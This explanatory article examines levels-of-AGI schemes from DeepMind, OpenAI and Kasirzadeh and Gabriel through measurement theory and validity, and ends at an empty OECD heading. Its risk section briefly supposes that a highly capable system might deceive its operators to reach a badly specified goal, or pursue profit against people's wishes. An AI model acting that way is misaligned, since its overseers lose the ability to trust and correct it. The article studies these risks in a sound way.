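# Levels of artificial general intelligence: how they are built and whether they are valid

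## What is an ordinal scale of machine intelligence?

Levels of artificial general intelligence are ordered categories for rating AI systems by how close they come to human ability or how far they exceed it. Google DeepMind has the best-known set. OpenAI has a set of five stages, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI on nine scales with five levels each. These are ordinal scales, which means they rank systems but do not by themselves give the distance from one level to the next. This limits what anyone can conclude from a rating.

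In its basic sense, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, meaning here tasks that need no body. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the paper that sets out DeepMind's levels, credit Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularizing the term among computer scientists from 2001. They also note that the definition doesn't specify which tasks count or which people to compare the system with. Two people can therefore apply it correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot, if one compares it with the average adult at writing short essays and the other compares it with accountants at keeping a year's books.

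People often disagree about what counts as AGI. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models already were AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These views contradict each other if AGI is a single yes-or-no threshold. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions and proposed a scale modeled on the levels of driving automation. It accommodates both views by placing the language models of 2023 at the "Emerging" level and OpenAI's threshold three levels higher. Morris and colleagues also wanted levels because a policymaker who watches only for the endpoint may miss risks that arrive before it.

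### Four types of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is the usual guide to when arithmetic on numbered levels makes sense. S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, wrote it after a British scientific committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure human sensation. The paper proposed testing any scale by how freely its numbers can be changed without losing anything the scale recorded. The more freely the numbers can be changed, the less they mean.

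The table gives Stevens's four types of scale. Its everyday examples come from Stevens and from *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its AI examples come from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025).

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Everyday example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any renumbering that keeps different classes apart | Numbers on football players | The type of a model's architecture |
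| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | A capability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, mass | Training time, energy use |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, so 10 and 20 degrees Celsius become 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is no longer double the first, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10. Gaps that are equal in Celsius are still equal in Fahrenheit, however. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, even the sizes of the gaps have no meaning. The scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, and renumbering the hardest mineral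 as 500 would lose no information.

Levels of AGI form an ordinal scale unless there is evidence of how far apart they are. Three of DeepMind's levels, numbered 2, 3 and 4, begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Neither the even spacing of the numbers nor the uneven spacing of the percentiles shows how much more ability a system needs to reach the next level.

### What happens to an average

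Averages of ordinal levels have no fixed meaning because they depend on the numbers used to label the levels. Suppose system A is at level 1 on one ability and level 3 on another, while system B is at level 2 on both. Both average 2. Relabeling level 3 as level 10 raises A's average to 5.5 and leaves B's at 2. Relabeling level 2 as 2.9 instead puts B ahead, 2.9 to 2. Both relabelings keep the levels in the same order, and neither changes the systems themselves.

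Order survives relabelling. B is still ahead on the first ability and A on the second. The share of cases at or above a level also survives. All of B's abilities and half of A's reach the middle level, whatever its number, while half of A's and none of B's reach the top level. As Stevens pointed out, the median survives too, because relabelling doesn't change the ranking, so the same case stays in the middle.

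The example illustrates a principle that Hand (1996) states in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*. A statement about a scale is empirically meaningful if no renumbering that the scale permits changes whether it is true. On an ordinal scale, "A's average is higher than B's" usually fails this test. It passes only if one system has at least as many abilities as the other at or above every level. For example, a system C with abilities at levels 2 and 3 has as many abilities as A at the top level and more at the middle level or above. C's average is therefore higher than A's under any relabelling that keeps the order (2.5 to 2 with the original numbers, 6 to 5.5 with the 10). Between A and B, one system has more abilities at or above one level and the other has more at or above another, so which average is higher depends on the numbers chosen.

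Not everyone accepts the restriction. Stevens, who classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, allowed averages a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, though the error depends on how uneven the intervals are. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who rely on Stevens's types ignore early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

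Operationalism also offers a principled defence of averaging, which Hand explains with rocks. Suppose someone ranks ten rocks by hardness, numbers them 1 to 10, and gives any new rock the number of the softest one that is harder than it. Anyone with the same ten rocks can repeat the procedure, average the results and use them to predict the average for other samples. On this view, "hardness" is what the procedure yields. An average of AGI levels could be defended in the same way, but it would describe systems under one particular numbering. Another numbering that kept the order would be just as correct, so the average would be a poor measure of how far AI has come.

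With more data, a scale can show the distance between levels as well as their order. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases a task's level on the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. The level is L = −log_B(p), where p is that share and B is a fixed base. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Each step up divides the number of successful people by the same factor, which is why the researchers claim a ratio scale. Because nobody has tested the whole world, they have a language model extrapolate from the people who took existing tests, and the spacing of the levels is only as accurate as those estimates.

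### The parts of a level scheme

Anyone who builds a set of levels has to settle five things, and DeepMind's scheme shows how much can remain open.

The designer of a scale must choose what property to rate. Morris and colleagues chose two: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. The designer then describes what a system must do to qualify for each level. For example, a "Competent" system must reach at least the 50th percentile. Percentiles are calculated relative to a reference population, the group of people with whom the rater compares the system. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

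A system gets many results but only one level, so the scheme also needs a rule for combining them. Morris and colleagues require the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks and decline to name a percentage, though they expect it to be very high but below 100. The percentage affects the rating, since a system that reached the 50th percentile on 85 percent of tasks would be Competent if the rule required a simple majority but not if it required 90 percent.

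The last part is the evidence, the tests or judgements that show where a system stands. Morris and colleagues describe what a good benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) would contain but do not propose one. They call their placement of example systems approximate.

### Comparison with people, or with a description

A scheme doesn't need a reference population if its levels describe what a system must be able to do, regardless of who else can do it. Educational testing distinguishes norm-referenced scores, which rank a person within a group, from criterion-referenced scores, which measure a person against a described skill or body of knowledge. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), the testing specialist James Popham traces the second idea to the psychologist Robert Glaser in 1963. Glaser had tested bomber crews during the Second World War by ranking trainees against earlier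 trainees. He later worked on teaching methods so effective that nearly every student scored close to the maximum, which made ranking them pointless.

Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 difficult words. In a criterion-referenced interpretation, a student who gets 90 percent right has mastered about 90 percent of the list. The same student may be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group spells. Popham insists that "criterion-referenced" describes the interpretation and not the test, since the same answers can be interpreted either way.

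DeepMind's percentile levels are norm-referenced, so they change when the comparison group changes. Romero and colleagues make the same complaint about "human-level" claims in general, which depend on the benchmark and on the people who happened to take it. Percentiles also have a ceiling, much as Glaser's rankings did, so two systems that both outperform every human share the highest level, however far apart their abilities are.

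Criterion-referenced levels avoid both problems, but Romero and colleagues point out that such scales have no common unit. A scheme might rate short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers a person can recall, and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) by a written description of each level, but level 3 on the first need not equal level 3 on the second. Even counting how many abilities reach the middle level, as in the example of A and B, assumes that the middle level is comparable across abilities. A scheme's designers have to show that it is.

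### Four claims behind a level

Someone who says a system has reached level 3 may be claiming up to four things: that the levels are ordered, that the boundary below level 3 marks a real difference, that other raters would assign the same level, and that the level predicts something. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

Order looks like the safest of them, and on a single task it often is. Across many tasks, Perrier warns, one system may excel where another lags, and then there may be only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking at all. A and B are such a pair. (A cumulative scale, on which whoever passes a level also passes every lower one, demands more still.)

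It is easier to draw a boundary between levels than to justify it. If a school calls students proficient when they get 90 percent of a 250-word spelling test right, the boundary is 225 words, but students who score 225 don't spell in a meaningfully different way from those who score 224. Zero degrees Celsius marks a real change because water freezes there. A boundary between levels of AGI would also mark a real change if systems just above it could do something that systems just below it could not, or if they created a new kind of risk.

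Agreement between ratings is a matter of reliability, which is the consistency of repeated measurements of something that has not changed. When levels rest on judgement, the natural check is to have several people rate the same system independently. Perrier notes that AI systems change through further training, sometimes in ways an outsider cannot observe, so if two ratings a month apart differ, the cause may be a careless rater or a changed system. Agreement also doesn't prove that ratings are accurate, since raters who share a mistake will agree on it.

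The claim that a scale predicts an outcome has its own test, called predictive validity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain that the investigator gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome that matters, and computes the correlation between the two. For AI levels, the outcome might be how much paid work a system takes over in the following year. A test can predict well without measuring what its name suggests. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if its scores predict good work.

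A measure has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Similarly, an AI system that does well on published exams may be generally able, or it may have seen similar questions in training. Testing it on new questions would help to tell which.

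Cronbach and Meehl require construct validation whenever no outcome or complete set of tasks fully defines the quality being measured. This applies to AGI. Morris and colleagues concede that no one can list every task a sufficiently general system could do, so a benchmark's tasks cannot simply be sampled from an agreed list.

Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an example of a measure that came to be accepted as valid. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a mercury column roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it revealed regularities that touch had obscured, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Kinetic theory then explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, scientists trusted the thermometer more than touch, even though agreement with touch had been the first evidence that it worked.

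## How does Google DeepMind assign a level of AGI?

Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind based the Levels of AGI on six principles that any definition of AGI should satisfy. They drew up the principles after reading nine earlier definitions and working out what was useful in each. They posted the first version of the paper, *Levels of AGI* (2023), in November 2023. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the work in July 2024 as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view. The researchers revised it in September 2025, under the title *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023, revised 2025), and changed the name of one level.

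### What nine earlier definitions contributed

Some of the nine definitions concern what happens inside a machine. The philosopher John Searle described "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Morris and colleagues considered this definition impractical because scientists don't agree on how to determine whether a machine is conscious. Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, defined it as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. But the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, performs well without learning the way humans do, so resembling the brain doesn't seem necessary.

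Alan Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of whether a person exchanging text with a hidden partner can tell if it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues say that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and that language models already pass some versions of it. But they agree with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks. What it can do is also easier to measure, and more important to anyone judging the machine's effects.

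Other definitions start from tasks. Legg and Goertzel's definition, which covers the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is close to the one Morris and colleagues adopted. Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Gary Marcus's requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability. Morris and colleagues drew on both for the idea that an AGI must be able to learn new skills. Marcus also proposed five tests: understanding a movie, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching tests to a definition but doubt that passing these five would be enough to qualify a system as AGI.

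OpenAI's charter and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, both define ability in economic terms. An advantage of the charter's standard is that economic value is measurable. However, artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and a system might be capable of valuable work that nobody uses it for, perhaps because the law forbids it. Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the complexity of this test but warn that a system aiming only at profit could act in ways people don't want.

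The last of the nine is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about the language models of 2023. Morris and colleagues reply that attempting a wide range of tasks isn't enough, because a model that can attempt both programming and mathematics but is often wrong does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count.

### The six principles and their reasons

Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to focus on capabilities, not the processes behind them, so a system could qualify without thinking as humans do or being conscious. They allow that later definitions could include processes if interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, one day makes them measurable.

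They also want a definition to cover both generality and performance, which is their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic but has no generality, while a chatbot that discusses everything unreliably is general but performs poorly.

A definition should also focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical tasks would add to a system's generality, but Morris and colleagues don't require them, partly because robots lag behind software. They concede that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world, which would make a body necessary for some routes to AGI but not part of the definition. They do require metacognition, because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. A general system therefore has to learn new skills, and it should know when to ask a person for help.

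Morris and colleagues rate systems on their potential, whether or not they have been deployed. If AGI meant replacing a certain share of workers, no system could qualify until employers had replaced that many workers with it. Laws or public opposition could delay this replacement for years, even if the system were capable of the work. Developers would also have to release a system, which may be unsafe, to find out whether it was AGI.

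Ecological validity, a term from psychology, is how closely a test resembles real life. For Morris and colleagues, it means testing systems on tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. This may rule out some traditional AI tests, which researchers chose because a computer could score them easily.

The final principle is to define the path to AGI and not just its endpoint. Morris and colleagues intend each level to have its own tests, risks, and changes in how people work with AI. They think the "Competent AGI" level best matches many of the earlier definitions, including those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman.

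### The matrix

Morris and colleagues arrange the levels in a table with rows for performance and two columns for generality. A "narrow" system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a "general" one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, and the entries in the last column reflect the systems of 2023.

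| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; language models at short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
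| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

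Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, is in the general column because its workers can do almost anything, and at Level 0 because none of them is an AI. AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, but it is at Superhuman, the top level, because it does this better than the world's top scientists. Levels are assigned to systems rather than tasks, so two chess programs can be at different levels, as Deep Blue is at Exceptional and Stockfish is at Superhuman.

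To reach Level 1 (Emerging), a system has to match an unskilled person, while every higher level compares it with adults who have the skill. An AI system that does worse than an unskilled person has no level, because Level 0 is for things that are not AI.

The "Exceptional" level was previously called "Virtuoso". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) renamed it in another DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, because they thought "Exceptional" described the level better. Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in their revision that September. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile, so systems rated "Virtuoso" remain at the same level.

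Morris and colleagues point out that a system able to do things no human can, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals, would by definition outperform all humans at them. A Level 5 system, or ASI, might therefore cover a wider range of tasks than systems at lower levels, including some for which no human score exists.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and other DeepMind researchers, takes "Competent AGI" from the table as its working meaning of AGI but sets a higher bar for superintelligence (ASI) than Level 5. A system slightly better than the best individual at every task would be an ASI for Morris and colleagues, but Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

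The table has six levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The criticism matters most for systems between narrow and general. For example, a program might do ten kinds of office work as well as the median clerk but be unable to do mathematics, write fiction or learn another job. "Competent AGI" would be the wrong label for it, but "Competent Narrow AI" would understate its breadth, since that label also applies to a program that does only one kind of office work.

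### How the chatbots of 2023 got their rating

A rater compares a general system with people on each task, then assigns the highest level that the system reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues did this informally for ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in September 2023. They judged the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1, Emerging AGI, overall. To reach Competent AGI, the chatbots would have needed to perform at the Competent level on a broad enough set of tasks.

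The rule sets a minimum, so a Competent AGI may be Expert or even Superhuman at some tasks. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris (2024), wrote in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the chatbots showed Competent or even Expert performance on some narrow tasks, and that she expected this unevenness to be typical of AGI. A single level doesn't show that, so the researchers want developers to report the mix of levels in a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits.

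The evidence for these ratings was thin. Morris and colleagues relied on published descriptions and their own use of the systems, and they gave no scores. Their rating of DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, shows how much a rating can depend on judgement. They called it Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. However, the Expert level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of people skilled at drawing, and most people are not. They withheld the next level because DALL-E 2 often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text.

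Morris and colleagues added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that got the best pictures out of it. People who could were selling their prompts online. Two of the principles conflict here. DALL-E 2 is Expert if it is rated on its potential, since a skilled user can get Expert pictures from it. But Morris and colleagues also want tests to approximate real use, and by that standard it is Competent. The rater's choice of who operates the system during the test can therefore change its rating by a level.

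### A separate scale for autonomy

A level of AGI describes how well a system does tasks, not how much people let it do alone. The levels of driving automation, which inspired the scheme, describe how the car and driver divide the work, so the numbers on the two scales don't correspond. A fully self-driving car is at Level 5 on the driving scale, but Morris and colleagues would call it Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI. In the first version of the paper, they leaned towards Level 5 because they suspected that the public wouldn't accept self-driving cars as safe unless the cars drove better than any human.

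Morris and colleagues propose six Levels of Autonomy to describe how people and AI divide work. For each level, the table lists the capability they think would make it likely and some of the risks it would bring.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable | The risks that exist already |
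| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarizing documents, generating code | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
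| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, a widespread sense of purposelessness |
| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Expert" means different things on the two scales. An Expert AGI matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, while "AI as an Expert" means that the AI leads the work.

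A capability level "unlocks" an autonomy level when people could successfully deploy AI in that role and would adopt it. Morris and colleagues distinguish capabilities that make a role possible from those that make it likely. For example, they think an Emerging AGI could act as a collaborator, but that this becomes likely only with a Competent AGI or an Expert Narrow AI.

An AI system that is capable of a more autonomous role doesn't have to be used in that role. Even after cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners and driving examiners may need cars without automation. Some people will want to drive for pleasure, and a person may have to take over when extreme weather blocks the sensors. Similarly, a developer could build an AGI and choose to deploy it only as a consultant.

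The Consultant role is likely with an Emerging AGI, but a narrow system needs to be Expert to play it. Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to the uneven abilities of general systems. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people will tend to use it for those. Whether a system can play a role therefore depends on how well it does the particular task, and its overall level is only a rough guide to that. A company that wants an AI to summarize contracts learns more from testing it on contracts than from knowing that it is an Emerging AGI.

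Besides performing well, a system acting as a collaborator, expert or agent may need to tell when to ask for help and understand what other people think and want. Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous agent acts as people intend without constant supervision. Exceptional AGI would not by itself make full autonomy safe, because a system could outperform 99 percent of skilled adults at most tasks and still use its abilities for something its developers never wanted.

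Morris and colleagues describe the unlocking levels as predictions and offer no data for them. A researcher could test their predictive validity by recording how people use systems at each level, but would first need reliable ratings of the systems.

### How the levels relate to risk

Morris and colleagues expect the risks to change as AI moves up the levels. Below Expert AGI, they think most risks come from what people do with AI, accidentally or maliciously, though systems may also carry out tasks incorrectly. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace workers in one industry after another. They expect the most extreme risks, including threats to humanity's survival, mainly from Exceptional AGI and ASI. For example, a system that outperforms its operators at most tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

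The speed of progress could be dangerous too. If the first country to build an ASI gained a large military advantage, other countries might have little time to respond through diplomacy or regulation.

A system's autonomy can change its risks even if its capability stays the same. For example, if lawyers consult an Expert AGI that drafts legal contracts and they check its drafts, the main danger may be that they trust it too much. If the same AGI runs the whole process and a lawyer only signs the contract, far fewer lawyers may have work. Morris and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to cover the level of AGI and the level of autonomy together.

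An overall level is difficult to use as a warning sign. Shah and colleagues chose Exceptional AGI to illustrate the systems their safety plan covers, but they say nobody can pinpoint one capability level at which the risks will emerge, because different harms depend on different capabilities. Morris and colleagues say the order in which a system acquires skills also matters. For example, strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that has not yet acquired strong ethical reasoning. Such a system might still be an Emerging AGI, since chemical engineering is a small part of what people can do.

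The AI company Anthropic took a more direct approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in 2023. Its AI Safety Levels depend on dangerous capabilities, and each level has its own precautions. Morris and colleagues suggest that a test of AGI could include items matched to those capabilities, which would connect their levels to specific dangers and precautions. They lean towards testing for abilities such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, because most of these also have legitimate uses. They would run the tests in an isolated environment, but acknowledge that publishing them could help malicious people train systems in those abilities.

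### What the paper leaves open

Applying the levels strictly would require a list of tasks, the share of them that a system must pass, a decision on whether any are compulsory, and a benchmark. Morris and colleagues deliberately left all four open because they thought the work was too complex for one group and wanted people from many organizations and disciplines to take part.

Because nobody could complete the list of tasks, Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. It would cover language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and some tasks would be open-ended enough to need human judges. They would also consider tests from psychology, but only after checking that these measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. If a system passed most of the benchmark, including tasks that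 testers had just added, Morris and colleagues would treat it as general for practical purposes. The system might still fail at some tasks, but these would probably be too unusual to matter.

A system's level can depend on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Suppose a system is Competent at writing and Emerging at mathematics. On a benchmark with 20 writing tasks and 5 mathematics tasks, it is Competent at 80 percent of the tasks. With 5 writing tasks and 20 mathematics tasks, it is Competent at 20 percent. Under a simple majority rule, the same system would be a Competent AGI on the first benchmark and an Emerging AGI on the second.

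Morris and colleagues call the share of tasks a system must pass an open research question. They expect it to be below 100 percent because a system with a few gaps could still have a large impact, and because people are generally intelligent despite their own gaps. But their remarks are not fully consistent. They speak of passing "the majority" of a benchmark and also expect the required share to be very high. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. By that standard, a system could pass the majority and still be disqualified for failing the rest.

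It is also unclear whether some tasks are compulsory. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, which suggests that a system without them can't be an AGI. When they discuss testing, however, they leave open whether metacognitive tasks must always be required. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks test the metacognitive ability to learn a new skill, and a system passes all the others. With a pass mark of 90 percent, it qualifies as general unless the learning tasks are compulsory.

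Until researchers settle these questions, every rating is provisional, because two careful raters could assign different levels to the same system without either making a mistake. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris and Legg co-wrote, called the levels a first step and proposed a way to test ten separate abilities. The missing rules matter little for the chatbots of September 2023, which were Competent at so few tasks that a different pass mark would hardly have changed their level. But the level of a system that is Competent at three-quarters of all tasks would depend entirely on the pass mark.

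## How are the OpenAI and OECD scales built?

DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs on a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's five stages describe the kind of work an AI can do, from holding a conversation to doing the work of a whole organization. The OECD rates AI separately on nine human abilities, each with five levels that describe what AI can do.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented its stages to employees at a company-wide meeting in July 2024, and the public learned of them through the press. Bloomberg reported them on July 11 and reproduced an internal document. The document's one-line definitions also appear in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

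| Stage | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | How well the AI must converse |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Which people and which problems |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Which actions, and under how much supervision |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | How much of the invention must be the AI's own |
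| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | How large the organization is, and how well the AI must do its work |

According to *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024), executives told employees that Reasoners would do basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. This gives the stage a reference population, but it is loosely defined, since a chemist and a historian with doctorates could not do each other's work. It is also unclear which problems are "basic" for someone with that much education.

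The executives placed OpenAI's systems at the Chatbots stage and "on the cusp" of Reasoners. According to The Decoder, the company also demonstrated a model based on GPT-4 with some new abilities approaching human-like thinking. Outsiders didn't see the demonstration, so they can't check the rating against it. OpenAI wrote a paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, but has not published it, so outsiders have only the short definitions.

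Axios suggested that AI companies might be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. DeepMind's scheme is incomplete too, but Morris and colleagues listed the decisions they had left to others. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's definitions whether the company has made those decisions privately or not at all.

### Why the order may not hold

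The stages are different activities, and a system can do any of them well or badly. An agent that can only book a restaurant table and one that can spend a month running experiments would both fit the definition of Agents, because both take actions. The definition doesn't require them to solve problems as well as a person, let alone one with a doctorate.

A system can reach the Agents stage without reaching the two stages before it. A self-driving car takes actions for hours at a time but can't hold a conversation or work through a physics problem. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures and that DeepMind's table places at the Superhuman level, would be an Innovator that had skipped the first three stages. A biologist can use its predictions to help design a drug, so it can aid in invention, but it doesn't converse or act on its own. Human organizations don't follow the order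 either, since a bakery can run without employing an inventor or anyone with a doctorate.

Read literally, then, the stages are not cumulative, and it is unclear how to rate a system that skips one. A self-driving car would be at stage 3 if systems are rated by the highest stage whose definition they meet, but it would not have reached stage 1 if they must also meet every earlier definition.

The order is easier to defend as a forecast about general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. An agent needs to reason fairly well to finish long tasks, because mistakes accumulate. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. Better reasoning would raise that figure, so OpenAI may have expected useful agents to arrive after good reasoners. But by this argument, agents only need to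 be reliable at the tasks they do, and many of those tasks don't call for doctorate-level problem solving. We would need to observe general-purpose systems to find out whether they reach the stages in order.

### Where AGI and superintelligence would fall

None of OpenAI's five stages is called AGI, although the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Goldman asked whether AGI would arrive with Organizations, with Innovators, or at some sixth stage. The Decoder matched Organizations to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The match is plausible but inexact, because no single organization does most economically valuable work, and an AI could do an organization's work without outperforming the people who did it before.

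The upper stages of OpenAI's scale arguably already describe superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many very general areas of thought. He says it could come from greater speed, better thinking, or many smaller intelligences working together. An AI that does the work of an organization resembles many intelligences working together, and one that makes inventions beyond human ability would think better than people do. Even a Reasoner might qualify through speed, if it solved a doctoral student's problems in seconds and also knew every field.

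The definitions also allow a more modest reading. An AI can aid in invention by searching old patents, as a research assistant would, and it can do the work of a ten-person company no better than those ten people did. This would fall far short of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which involves outperforming large groups of experts, and even further short of the one Goldman attributes to OpenAI, a system more intelligent than all humans put together. The objection is strong if the organization is a large pharmaceutical company whose work the AI does better and faster, and weak if it is a small travel agency, but OpenAI's one-line definition covers both.

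Goldman speculated that the vagueness might suit OpenAI, partly because the term AGI had become so loaded and partly because declaring AGI would have affected the company's contract with Microsoft. Whatever its motives, OpenAI writes its own definitions, keeps the details private and rates itself, so outsiders have little reason to rely on its ratings.

### Separate levels for the properties of agents

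OpenAI's Agents stage combines properties that can vary separately, such as how independently a system acts and how much it can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate these two properties separately, as autonomy and efficacy, on scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines an agent's power over its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so an agent confined to a simulation scores lower than one with the same control in the physical world. They also rate an agent's generality and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

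| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or exceeds ChatGPT-3.5 on every property, so it ranks higher. Waymo's car is ahead of both on autonomy and efficacy but behind them on generality, so ranking it against them requires a rule for weighing the properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a model's profile can change when developers connect it to new tools. Giving a chatbot a web browser could therefore make it an agent in OpenAI's sense, even if its reasoning stayed the same.

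### Who built the OECD's scales

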